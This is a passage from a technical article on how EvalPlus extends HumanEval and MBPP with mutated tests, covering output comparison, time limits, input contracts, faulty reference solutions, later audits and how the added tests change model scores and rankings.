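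Long seeds also have a drawback. When a bug depends on one item in a long list, most mutations change something else. In the example with the students' marks, suppose the mutator chooses uniformly at every point. The chance of the first change, from 85 to 86, is then the product of 1/3 for the dictionary rule, 1/2 for the student, 1/4 for the list rule, 1/2 for the mark and 1/2 for adding instead of subtracting, which is 1 in 96. If Ann had 100 marks instead of two, the chance of making the same change to that mark would be 1 in 4,800.

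A mutator can also target its changes instead of choosing them uniformly. *Generator-Based Fuzzers with Type-Based Targeted Mutation* (2024) uses the information that types carry about an input's structure to direct mutation towards particular parts of a program's code. EvalPlus changes random parts of random inputs. This takes little compute and works on any function, but it is best suited to bugs triggered by inputs similar to a seed, such as a "<" that should be "≤", a repeated item that the program counts twice, or a failure on a list emptied by one deletion.

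## How does a mutated input become a fair test?

When the mutator adds an 8 to the second list of `[5,3,2,8], [3,2]`, it produces a new input for the `common()` task but not the expected output. EvalPlus gets that output by running the reference solution on the new input. The resulting test is fair only if the function is supposed to handle that input and the reference solution handles it correctly.

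### Comparing outputs

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and treats a difference in output as a sign of a bug. When Winterer and colleagues compared two solvers this way, they trusted neither, so a disagreement showed only that at least one was wrong. EvalPlus treats the reference solution as correct, so any difference counts as a failure of the model's program.

Running the reference solution takes very little time. In the example run in EvalPlus's instructions, computing the expected outputs for all 164 HumanEval tasks took about 15 seconds, and the software can reuse those outputs for every model.

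By default, Liu and colleagues require the two outputs to match exactly. They make an exception for floats, because computers round them. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can return slightly different results. EvalPlus accepts an absolute difference of up to 10⁻⁶, unless HumanEval sets another tolerance for the task.

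A fixed tolerance works less well for very large outputs. Above about 8.6 billion, neighbouring floats in Python are more than 10⁻⁶ apart, so outputs must again match exactly, and a correct program can fail because of a harmless rounding difference.

Some tasks have more than one right answer. HumanEval's task 32 asks for a number at which a polynomial equals zero. The polynomial x³ − x equals zero at −1, 0 and 1, so a correct program may return a different number from the reference solution. A fair test has to put the returned number into the polynomial and check that the result is close to zero.

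### Time limits

A test also needs a time limit, because a wrong program may never finish. HumanEval originally allowed three seconds for all of a task's tests together. With 1,000 tests, that would leave 3 milliseconds for each, so Liu and colleagues gave every test its own limit:

time limit = max(200 ms, 4 × the reference solution's time)

The model's program gets four times as long as the reference solution takes, with a minimum of 200 ms. If the reference takes 100 ms, the program gets 400 ms. If the reference takes 10 ms, the program gets 200 ms instead of 40 ms. Without the minimum, a brief delay on the computer could make a correct program fail.

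The minimum time limit has risen repeatedly. According to EvalPlus's release notes, it was 0.05 seconds at first, with a factor of 2 instead of 4. Version 0.1.6 raised both because some test machines were slow, and version 0.2.1 raised the minimum to 0.5 seconds. The default later became one second. The instructions that give this figure advise raising the limits if a slow machine gives unstable results, and warn against running 64 tests in parallel on a four-core machine.

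A time limit that includes the time needed to start a new process can make correct programs fail. This happened in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), which used other test software. On a busy Windows machine, many correct programs failed their own tests until Farrag timed only the program itself.

Because the time limit is at least one second, the factor of 4 matters only when the reference solution takes more than 250 ms. If the reference takes 10 ms, a program 100 times slower can still pass. Such a generous limit seems reasonable for a benchmark of correctness. EvalPlus now has a separate benchmark for speed, EvalPerf, which counts processor instructions instead of seconds.

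### Input contracts

In HumanEval's task 59, the programmer must find the largest prime factor of a number n and is told to assume that n is greater than 1 and not prime. If the mutator starts from 12, adding or subtracting 1 gives 13 or 11, which are both prime. Starting from another number, it could eventually reach 1, which has no prime factors. Given 1 as input, one correct program might return 1, another might return None, and a third might crash, so it would be unfair to compare any of them with the reference solution on that input.

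EvalPlus discards mutated inputs that violate the input contract, a Python assertion such as `assert n > 1` that raises an error if the condition is false.

In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) checked the correct reference solution for task 59 with CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks a stated condition. A language model had written the condition for checking the output but had left out the restriction on n, so CrossHair wrongly reported a bug at n = 1.

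Their formal definition of a bug makes the role of the contract clear. Let V be the set of valid inputs, P(x) the output of the model's program on input x, and R(x) the correct output. Then P is wrong if

P(x) ≠ R(x) for at least one x in V.

A difference in output on an input outside V, the set of valid inputs, is not evidence of a bug. The contract is the tester's attempt to describe V. A contract that is too loose admits invalid inputs and causes false rejects, while one that is too strict removes valid inputs that might have exposed a bug and causes false accepts.

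Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. The other 81 have none, so their tests are fair only if all correct programs for a task give the same output on every input the mutator can produce.

They also suggest including contracts in the prompt. For example, `assert n > 1` makes it clear that 0 is not a valid input. But a contract describes only the inputs, so it can't clarify a vague description of what the function should return.

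### Checking a precondition in Lean

VeriScale makes the same check with Verina's formal preconditions. Bai and colleagues illustrate it with the input `[1,2,1]` for the binary-digit task.

Lean first checks the syntax and types. The input passes, because it is a list of natural numbers. Lean then tries to establish two opposite statements:

- Every digit is 0 or 1.
- It is not true that every digit is 0 or 1.

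The first attempt fails because of the 2, and the second succeeds, so the input is invalid.

Bai and colleagues try both statements because failing to establish that an input is valid doesn't show that it's invalid. Lean might simply be unable to evaluate the precondition. If neither attempt succeeds, a second stage simplifies the precondition and searches for counterexamples to each statement. If this also finds nothing, or runs out of time, Bai and colleagues drop the input.

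A Python contract for this task could be a single line, `assert all(d in (0, 1) for d in digits)`, which Python would run. Lean can also express conditions that no program can easily compute, for example that a number with some property exists, so it sometimes cannot decide whether an input meets them. Dropping the undecided inputs avoids unfair tests, but tasks with complicated preconditions may lose more inputs than tasks with simple ones.

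Neither method checks that the condition itself is right. If the precondition for the binary task had wrongly allowed the digit 2, Lean would have confirmed that `[1,2,1]` was valid.

### Faulty reference solutions

Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and compared the new versions with the originals, again by differential testing. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11% of the tasks:

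| Defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 10 |
| Missed edge case, such as an empty list | 5 |
| Too slow on inputs of reasonable size | 3 |

Their example of wrong logic is task 124, `valid_date`, which should check whether a date in month-day-year form is valid. With the variable names shortened, one of its checks was:

```python
if m in [4, 6, 9, 11] and d < 1 or d > 30:
    return False
```

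The programmer meant to reject a day below 1 or above 30 in April, June, September and November. But Python applies `and` before `or`, so it reads the condition as if it had these brackets:

```python
if (m in [4, 6, 9, 11] and d < 1) or d > 30:
    return False
```

For 12-31-1999, m is 12 and d is 31. The part in brackets is false because December is not in the list. But 31 is greater than 30, so the whole condition is true and the function rejects the date. The same line rejects the 31st of every month that has one. The correct version puts the brackets around the two tests on d, `(d < 1 or d > 30)`.

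None of HumanEval's original tests for this task exposed the error, but one of EvalPlus's generated inputs did.

This mistake hardly mattered when the benchmark had only its original tests, because their expected outputs were fixed in advance. With differential testing, the expected output of every added test comes from the reference solution. If Liu and colleagues had kept the original `valid_date`, a correct program would have failed on 12-31-1999, and a program with the same missing brackets would have passed. They therefore had to repair the reference solutions before using them to check other programs.

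Comparing a reference solution with its rewrite reveals a defect only if the two versions behave differently, so it misses any mistake that both programmers make.

### The price of more tests

A single unfair test can reject every correct program for a task, and the risk of including one grows with the number of tests. Suppose each test independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unfair. A task with seven tests, HumanEval's median, then has a 0.07% chance of containing an unfair test. With 980 tests, close to the median for HumanEval+, the chance is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁸⁰, or about 9%.

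The faults aren't independent. A missing line in a contract or a wrong line in a reference solution usually affects many inputs for the same task, so a given number of unfair tests will spoil fewer tasks than this calculation suggests. The calculation still shows that a very low error rate per test can produce a noticeable error rate per task.

Unlike false accepts, false rejects limit the score any model can achieve. They lower the scores of strong models most, because those models would otherwise have solved the spoiled tasks. If the tests decide a training reward, a correct program that they reject loses its reward.

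### Corrections to HumanEval+ and MBPP+

The EvalPlus developers have devoted much of their maintenance work to fixing such faults. Their release notes list corrections to HumanEval+ by task number. In the table, "oracle" means how a test decides whether an output is right.

| EvalPlus version | Tasks with corrected contracts | Other corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.6 | 0, 3, 9, 53, 75, 129, 148 | Reference solution: 140 |
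| 0.1.7 | 6, 116, 126 | Extreme inputs removed: 32 |
| 0.2.0 | 1, 2, 28, 32, 35, 99, 160 | Tests: 0, 3, 9, 148; prompt: 114 |
| 0.2.1 | None | Oracle: 32 |

These corrections affect 19 tasks, about one in nine, and five needed more than one round. Version 0.3.1, from October 2024, made further changes to contracts and oracles without listing the task numbers, so the full count is probably higher.

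Contracts account for most of the list, with corrections on 17 tasks, while only one reference solution needed correction. This may be because Liu and colleagues had just rewritten and tested the reference solutions but had to write the contracts from scratch. Even task 53, which asks only for the sum of two numbers, needed a contract correction.

Task 32, the polynomial task, appears in three consecutive versions. The developers first removed extreme inputs, then corrected the contract, and finally corrected the oracle.

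MBPP had more serious problems. The developers took its roughly 427 hand-checked tasks and removed the ill-formed ones, leaving 399. They also repaired some reference solutions and raised the average number of tests per task from 3.1 to 108.5. In April 2024 they removed another 21 tasks because MBPP's own tests for them were wrong, leaving 378. They also improved the oracle and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 percentage points.

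Removing the broken tasks could by itself explain a rise of that size. A model that solved 70% of the 399 tasks solved about 279. If it failed all 21 broken tasks, removing them would raise its score to 279 out of 378, or 74%.

The developers expected the same rise on MBPP's original tests as on the extended ones. So these false rejects came mainly from the original benchmark rather than from mutation.

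In June 2024 the developers corrected three more MBPP+ reference solutions, for tasks 102, 459 and 559. According to EvalPlus's news list, a separate project, EvalArena, helped with these corrections.

### Independent audits

Two studies from November 2026 checked the corrected benchmarks in the course of other work. They found few outright errors but many tasks with unclear descriptions.

Farrag was studying how often language models reject correct programs when they review code, and needed to know which programs were correct. To find out, Farrag ran existing programs against the strongest public tests available, including HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Of HumanEval's 164 original reference solutions, 17 failed HumanEval+, close to the 18 defects that Liu and colleagues had reported three years earlier.

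Farrag then compared the disputed programs with their written task descriptions and confirmed 19 real defects. In another 8 cases, the description left open whether the input was allowed or what the answer should be, and in 3 cases the tests expected the wrong output. These counts cover all the test suites in the study, so some of the faults may lie outside EvalPlus.

MBPP+ fared worse than HumanEval+. It covered 35 of the MBPP tasks in the study, but Farrag could not use its tests for 4 of them because the MBPP+ reference solution either failed the original tests or took a different number of arguments. On another task, the MBPP+ reference had the same defect as the original, so comparing the two could not reveal it. HumanEval+ also missed a defect in the original reference solution for task 141, which passed all of the HumanEval+ tests.

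Extreme inputs also made it unclear whether some programs were defective. A later round of checks, which included Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, found 39 more defective programs. In 22 of them, the only defect appeared at a numeric limit, for example where a number becomes too large for its type. One could reasonably call this a bug or say that such numbers fall outside the task's intended scope. Farrag reported results under both readings. For reviewers who gave only a verdict, the measured rate of wrongly rejecting programs was 3.7% under one reading and 5.0% under the other.

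*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), the second study, started with all 542 tasks in the two benchmarks and excluded two whose reference solutions failed their own tests in Dong's setup. One was again HumanEval's task 32. The setup, rather than the benchmark, could have caused the failures, but they affect at most 0.4% of the tasks.

Dong then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write two programs for each of the remaining 540 tasks. Of the 1,080 programs, 110 passed the original tests but failed the added ones. The added tests are meant to catch such programs. Two AI models rated whether the task description determined the tests' expected output. For 68 of the 110 programs, both rated the output as undetermined.

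If that is right, more than half of these failures came from inputs where the description does not support the expected answer. Some of the 68 programs may still be wrong for other reasons, but the tests would have caught far fewer than 110 clear mistakes.

The exact figure is open to doubt because no human rated the programs, and one of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study and wrote the rating rules. The ratings also depended heavily on those rules. Of the 110 programs, Dong looked closely at 57 that a first group of AI reviewers had never flagged. Under an earlier set of rules, 46 of these counted as failures on inputs that the original tests didn't cover. Under the new rules, the two raters agreed that the description didn't determine the correct answer for 44 of the 57. A third model, which answered a narrower question about the 57, put the number at 38, but it gave consistent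 answers on only 7 of the 11 items it rated twice.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, had already named 12 MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Dong's programs failed the added tests on 11 of these, and the raters called the description insufficient for 9 of the 11. This gives the ratings some support where the two studies overlap, but it can't show whether the raters were too quick to blame the description on the other tasks.

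One of the 12 is MBPP's task 294, which is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, whether it is an integer or a float. The description doesn't rule out floats, but the tests accept only the largest integer. For the list `[3, 4.5, "five"]`, the model's program would return 4.5, while the expected answer would be 3.

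A contract that excluded floats could fix this task by removing the inputs on which the two readings differ, so both kinds of program would pass. The alternative is to rewrite the description. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of code models, had already warned that unclear descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP unfairly penalise models whose programs follow another reasonable reading.

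Correcting the reference solution does not fix an ambiguous task description. A new reference solution can change which reading counts as right, but a model is given only the description, which does not show which reading that is. The list by Richter and Papadakis still includes tasks 102 and 459, whose reference solutions EvalPlus had corrected two years earlier.

Maintainers also cannot find all such tasks by looking for disagreement among a model's own programs. Richter and Papadakis sampled programs repeatedly from three models. On more than 10% of MBPP tasks and 3% of HumanEval tasks, a model's programs all behaved alike on the test inputs but differently from the reference solution. Someone has to read the task description to tell whether the programs share a mistake or follow a reasonable reading that the task's author did not intend.

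## How many more wrong programs do the added tests catch?

A year before EvalPlus, Li, Choi and colleagues reduced false accepts in a coding benchmark by mutating existing test inputs (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). They needed stricter tests than the public ones for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system that writes programs for programming competitions.

### AlphaCode's mutated tests

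The CodeContests dataset contains problems from the competition website Codeforces. The site does not show tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the dataset's creators could collect only some of the tests. To make more, they raised or lowered integers, swapped or changed characters in strings, and flipped bits in binary inputs. They stopped work on each problem once it had 200 new tests or had used ten hours of processor time.

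CodeContests includes a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output on it. Correct programs often behave differently on an invalid input, so this check removes many invalid inputs without contracts that define which inputs are valid. It also removes valid inputs that have several right answers. The check was possible because CodeContests has hundreds of human submissions per problem. Liu and colleagues could not have used it on HumanEval, which has one reference solution per task.

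To measure false accepts, Li, Choi and colleagues randomly chose 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved, and read one passing program for each. They did the same for HumanEval and for APPS, another collection of programming problems.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | False accepts | False accepts or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not measured |
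| CodeContests, before | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

In CodeContests, the number of false accepts fell from 31 in 50 to 2 in 50. This drop can't all be attributed to mutation, because the researchers also removed problems that still had too few tests or whose tests all had the same answer. With a sample of only 50, the true rate after these changes could be as high as about 14%, still far below the 62% measured before them.

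The new tests were much less effective at catching slow programs. After the changes, 42% of the programs were correct but too slow for the competition's limits. This fits the kinds of mutation used, which mostly keep an input about the same length. A slow program usually fails only on a very large input, and Codeforces had not displayed its largest test inputs in full.

The 30% for HumanEval does not mean that 30% of all passing programs are wrong. The model was weak and had 200 attempts at each task, so on some tasks the only programs that passed may have done so by luck. The figure still suggests that HumanEval needed better tests.

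### HumanEval+ in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on HumanEval with both the original tests, which average 9.6 per task, and the extended tests, which average 764.1. For most models, they sampled 200 programs per task at each temperature of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, where a higher temperature makes a model's choices more random. They also generated one program per task by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. To save time and money, they tested GPT-4 only with greedy decoding and sampled ChatGPT only at 0.8.

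The greedy scores are the easiest to interpret, because each one is simply the share of the 164 tasks that the model solved. The table converts the percentages for seven models into tasks:

| Model | Original tests | Extended tests | Programs that passed the original tests | Of these, failed the added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 145 | 20 (13.8%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama-34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 120 | 14 (11.7%) |
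| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 120 | 16 (13.3%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 117 | 7 (6.0%) |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 85 | 15 (17.6%) |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 26 | 6 (23.1%) |
| SantaCoder-1.1B | 14.6% | 12.8% | 24 | 3 (12.5%) |

Of the 145 GPT-4 programs that passed HumanEval's tests, 20 failed the extended tests. The true number of wrong programs among the 145 may be slightly lower, because the EvalPlus developers later corrected some of the contracts, and some of the 20 may have failed unfair tests.

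The added tests caught wrong programs on some easy tasks and some hard ones. Extra tests make little difference for adding two numbers, because that task is easy to program and to test by hand. The models did worst on tasks with several conditions, such as splitting a string into words by different rules, and on tasks that required handling every kind of input, such as negative numbers in a prime test.

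### What the headline percentages mean

Liu and colleagues summarise their results as drops of up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. These are relative drops, not percentage points:

relative drop = (original score − extended score) / original score

GPT-4's greedy score falls by 12.2 percentage points, a relative drop of 13.8% (20/145). The two measures differ more for weak models. InCoder-6.7B has the largest relative drop for greedy decoding, 23.1%, but loses only 3.7 points. At k = 100, no model loses more than 11 points.

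Some percentages in the paper's text do not match its table. The text gives GPT-4's relative drop as 13.1%, which fits an extended score of 76.8% (126 tasks), but the table lists 76.2% (125 tasks). The example output in EvalPlus's instructions also shows 76.8% for GPT-4, so the text probably refers to a slightly different run or version of the tests. The text gives ChatGPT's drop as 12.6%, but the table implies 13.3%. At k = 1, InCoder-1.3B falls from 10.0% to 7.9%, a relative drop of 21%, which exceeds the stated maximum of 19.3%. These discrepancies do not change the overall result.

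The drop also depends on k, and does so differently for strong and weak models. ChatGPT loses 6.9 points at k = 1 but only 2.9 at k = 100. With 100 attempts it usually writes at least one correct program, so the task still counts as solved even if the added tests reject some of the others. StableLM-7B loses 0.1 points at k = 1 and 3.9 at k = 100. It rarely writes a correct program, so when a task counts as solved under the original tests, all the passing programs may be wrong.

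### Changes in the ranking

On the original tests with greedy decoding, ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and was three tasks ahead of Phind-CodeLlama. On the extended tests, it was two tasks behind WizardCoder-CodeLlama and six behind Phind-CodeLlama. Among the small models, SantaCoder-1.1B overtook InCoder-6.7B, a model six times its size, and Vicuna-7B overtook InCoder-1.3B.

Liu and colleagues take these reversals as evidence that too few tests can put models in the wrong order. But the two small pairs are separated by only one or two tasks, both before and after, and each model had only one program per task. The scores based on 200 samples are a useful check:

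| Model | Pass@1, original tests | Pass@1, extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| ChatGPT | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama-34B | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| SantaCoder-1.1B | 16.6% | 14.2% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.6% | 12.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10.9% | 10.3% |
| InCoder-1.3B | 10.0% | 7.9% |

Here the order is the same on both sets of tests, with Phind-CodeLlama ahead of ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama behind it. The comparison somewhat favors the other models over ChatGPT, because their scores come from whichever temperature suited them best. Still, for these models, sampling more programs determines their order at least as well as adding tests does. The evidence that the added tests lower scores is much stronger than the evidence that they reorder models.

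### Newer models on HumanEval+

GPT-4 had the best score on the extended tests in 2023, at 76.2%, but recent models score above 90%. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran HumanEval+ to check the software for their own benchmark of business tasks. Each model had five attempts per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.24%, GPT-6 Astra 94.76% and GPT-5.4 93.90%. Of the eight models run on both benchmarks, o3-pro scored lowest, at 90.73%.

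Given these results, the added tests can lower Claude Opus 5's score by at most 4.8 points and GPT-6 Astra's by at most 5.2, because no model can score above 100% on the original tests. In 2023, they lowered GPT-4's score by 12.2 points. Li, Ko and colleagues did not report scores on the original tests alone, so the actual drops for the two newer models could be as small as zero.

HumanEval+ also no longer separates strong models well. The eight models score within 4.5 points of each other, or about seven tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals of the best and worst overlap. On the business benchmark, the same models span 47 points, and o3-pro trails GPT-5.4 by 46 points, compared with only 3 on HumanEval+.

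GPT-6 Astra solved 155 of the 164 tasks on all five attempts. Its score of 94.76% corresponds to 777 successes in 820 attempts, so it passed only 2 of its 45 attempts at the other nine tasks. Occasional carelessness would give a more even mixture of passes and failures. The model either repeats the same mistake or reads those tasks in a way that the tests reject, and someone would have to read the failed programs to tell which. When Li, Ko and colleagues gave the model a Python interpreter and asked it to test its code first, its score rose by only 0.37 points. If some of the nine tasks have ambiguous descriptions, like those that Dong found in these benchmarks, even a careful programmer may not be able to expect a score of 100%.

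Memorisation could explain part of the improvement. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a model that saw a correct solution during training can pass both the original and the added tests without reasoning about unusual inputs. On the official EvalPlus leaderboard, the companies that build the models are responsible for avoiding this, and Li, Ko and colleagues say they cannot rule out memorisation.

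### Comparing the same programs on both sets of tests

Comparing a model's HumanEval score from one source with its HumanEval+ score from another does not show the current gap, because the prompt can change a score by as much as the added tests do. The EvalPlus leaderboard gives GPT-4o 87.2% on HumanEval+, while Li, Ko and colleagues got 85.4% with a direct prompt. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, GPT-4o scored 79.3% with the baseline prompt and between 75.0% and 87.8% across all 27 prompt versions. That range of 12.8 points is slightly larger than the drop the added tests caused for GPT-4 in 2023. For o3-mini, the range was 31.7 points.

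A reliable comparison has to run the same programs on both sets of tests. Two papers from 2026 do this for open models, most of them from 2024. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several in *ExecVerify*, a study of how to train models to follow a program's execution. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) adds Qwen2.5-7B, a general model without special training in code. All the scores below use greedy decoding.

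| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92.7% | 87.2% | 90.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 89.6% | 87.2% | 86.2% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 88.4% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.4% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 57.9% | 69.8% | 59.5% |

On HumanEval, the drops are between 2.4 and 5.5 points, less than half of GPT-4's drop in 2023. Even the weakest model here loses only 4.9 points, so the smaller drops are not just a result of scores approaching 100%. The added tests can still affect a comparison between models. The 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder solves five more tasks than the 14B version on the original tests, but the two tie on the extended ones.

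MBPP is different, with all five models losing more than 10 points and the largest Qwen model losing 15.1. The added tests reject 57 of that model's 341 passing programs, or about one in six. A copy of the 2023 EvalPlus leaderboard gives GPT-4 Turbo 83.5% on MBPP and 70.7% on MBPP+, so the added tests rejected 51 of its 333 passing programs, or 15%. The two results use different versions of the benchmark, because the developers later removed 21 broken tasks, but they don't suggest that the gap has closed.

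MBPP has only three original tests per task, so more wrong programs pass them and are left for the added tests to catch. But many of its task descriptions are unclear, so the drop in pass rate on MBPP is a less reliable measure of the number of wrong programs than the drop on HumanEval.

There is little public evidence on how the newest models perform on MBPP+. LLM Reference's *MBPP+* page, which collects scores from other sources, listed a best result of 83.1% in October 2026 but did not record the software used to produce it. If that score is roughly right, models have more room to improve on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+. The score alone doesn't show how many more wrong programs the added tests catch, because a model with that score could have anything from 83.1% to 100% on the original tests.

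The choice of tests also affects how large an improvement looks. Tang and colleagues' training method raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score by 5.9 points on MBPP but only 3.4 on MBPP+. On HumanEval, the model gained 2.5 points with the original tests and 0.7 points (about one task) with the extended tests.

### A new benchmark with the same problem

On new enough benchmarks, recent models still write programs that pass a small set of tests but fail a larger one. Bai and colleagues used VeriScale to extend the Lean benchmark Verina into VerinaPlus, raising the average number of input-output pairs per task from 5.89 to 370.07. GPT-5.5's score for writing programs fell from 96.83% to 86.24%, and the other seven models' scores fell too.

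GPT-5.5 solved 183 of Verina's 189 tasks under the original tests. The added tests rejected 20 of those 183 programs, or 10.9%, leaving 163 solved tasks. That rate is close to the 13.8% for GPT-4 on HumanEval three years earlier, although GPT-5.5 is a far stronger model.

This makes it less likely that recent models have stopped making the kind of mistake the added tests catch. The difference from HumanEval+ may have other causes. Models have seen much less Lean than Python, so they may make more mistakes in Lean. Some of the 20 programs may also be correct, because the expected outputs come from Verina's reference solutions, which may have defects, as some of HumanEval's did.

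With the added tests, checking a model's programs against 63 times as many input-output pairs took only 1.5 times as long on average, about six minutes instead of four.

### Bugs written to pass the original tests

All the results so far depend on which mistakes a model happens to make. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, 2026) looked for gaps in the tests directly, using program mutants. They gave a language model the task description, the correct program and the original tests, and asked it to add a subtle bug that none of those tests would catch but that would cause wrong answers on other valid inputs. The model had one attempt per task and could not run the code.

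They then ran each program mutant on the original tests and, if it passed, on EvalPlus's extended tests. For comparison, they repeated the experiment without showing the model the tests, and also used mutmut, a tool that makes simple changes by fixed rules. The table gives the number of program mutants that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The language model is Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful of the five they tried.

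| Source of the program mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the tests | 144 of 164 (87.8%) | 299 of 378 (79.1%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tests | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | 87 of 378 (23.0%) |
| mutmut | 126 of 2,841 (4.4%) | 195 of 3,427 (5.7%) |

The first row shows that for at least 144 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, a model can read the original tests and find a bug that they miss but the extended tests catch. With up to two more attempts and feedback on what went wrong, Gemini succeeded on 163 of the 164 HumanEval tasks and 366 of the 378 MBPP tasks.

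The bugs in the second row are closer to ordinary mistakes, because the model could not target gaps in the tests. On HumanEval, the original tests caught 143 of these bugs and the added tests caught another 20. On MBPP, the original tests caught 261 and the added tests another 87. The original tests therefore missed 12% of the bugs that either set caught on HumanEval, and 25% on MBPP. This supports the view that MBPP's larger drop comes at least partly from weaker tests and not only from vague descriptions.

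Across the language models, the typical bug that the original tests missed made the program fail roughly 10–30% of the extended tests, so most of these bugs were not obscure. If a bug affects 10% of inputs, seven randomly chosen tests would miss it almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and fifty would miss it about once in 200.

The extended tests also have gaps. When Gemini could see the original tests, 65 of its program mutants passed both sets. One of the researchers examined them by hand and sorted them as follows:

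| Verdict | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Real bug that the extended tests missed | 7 | 42 |
| Wrong only under one reading of an unclear description | 0 | 7 |
| Not a bug, because the program still does what the task asks | 2 | 7 |

For example, HumanEval's task 18 asks how many times one string occurs in another, and its extended tests never search for an empty string.

The 49 real bugs only approximate the number of tasks with gaps. The model wrote only one bug per task and never saw the extended tests, so a determined search would probably find more. But the count could also be too high, because only one person judged the bugs and some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, the 49 include a bug in MBPP's task 294, the unclear task about the maximum value in a mixed list.

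## How much of the gain is due to mutation itself?

The added tests in HumanEval+ reject 20 of the 145 GPT-4 programs that pass HumanEval's own tests. ChatGPT wrote about 30 of the added inputs for each task, and the mutator made hundreds more. Liu and colleagues report only the combined result, so ChatGPT's inputs alone might have caught most of the 20 programs.

Liu and colleagues also corrected reference solutions, wrote input contracts and gave each test its own time limit. Each of these changes can affect which programs pass.

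Later accounts sometimes credit mutation alone. *CodeContests+* (2025), which presents a dataset of tests for programming competitions, summarises the method as type-aware mutation that recombines a few existing tests, and leaves out the model-written seeds.

### Four test suites

To separate the two effects, researchers could run the same programs on four test suites, with the same reference solutions, contracts and time limits throughout:

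| | Without mutation | With mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | HumanEval | Original tests and inputs mutated from them |
| Original tests and ChatGPT's seeds | Seeds alone | HumanEval+ |

Even then, mutation's share of the gain would depend on whether it is counted before or after the seeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seeds alone reject 14 of the 20 programs, mutation of the original tests rejects 11, and the two together reject all 20. Mutation then adds 11 rejections if it is counted first, but only 6 if it is counted after the seeds. Someone who already has the seeds and is deciding whether to run the mutator needs the second number.

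A fifth suite with as many model-written inputs as HumanEval+ has tests would also help by showing whether mutation does anything that more prompts could not.

Liu and colleagues report scores only for the top-left and bottom-right suites, and no later study seems to have filled in the other two. Bai and colleagues did not run the seeds alone when they reused the method for VeriScale. Valentin and colleagues mutated only the benchmarks' own inputs, as in the top-right suite, but they did not test what model-written seeds would have added.

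The closest evidence comes from a different dataset, AlphaCode's, where most false accepts disappeared after researchers mutated existing tests without model-written seeds, though removing problems that had weak tests may also have helped. This suggests that mutation can probably catch many wrong programs when it starts from human-written tests. It may add much less when it starts from 30 model-written inputs that were already meant to be difficult.

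*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) compares its tests, which a language model helps to generate, with tests from the fuzzer AFL++. Of the programs that passed the AFL++ tests, 70% were correct, compared with 100% for HARDTESTGEN. The AFL++ tests also accepted only 30.4% of the correct programs, compared with 87.0%. The last two percentages match 7/23 and 20/23, so the sample may have included only 23 correct programs. AFL++ changes raw bytes without regard to type, so it is a poor stand-in for EvalPlus's mutator.

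Individual bugs don't show how much mutation itself contributes either. Liu and colleagues' conference slides list slow recursive Fibonacci programs among those the added tests catch. Such a program makes 177 function calls for n = 10 and about 30 million for n = 35, which takes Python several seconds. ChatGPT could expose it with one large seed, while the mutator would need 25 upward steps to get from 10 to 35. Either method could easily have exposed the faulty `common()` function, because an 8 in both lists is enough.

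### Removing redundant tests

Liu and colleagues ran one experiment that bears indirectly on this question. To make the suite smaller and faster to run, they looked for the few tests that catch most of the errors.

Test suite reduction starts with a list of requirements, such as "catch this wrong program". The smaller suite must meet every requirement that the full suite meets. Finding the smallest such suite is the set cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly for large suites, so the reduction uses a greedy method that repeatedly picks the test that meets the most unmet requirements until none remain.

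Suppose five tests catch six wrong programs, A to F:

| Test | Wrong programs it catches |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |
| 4 | E |
| 5 | A, B |

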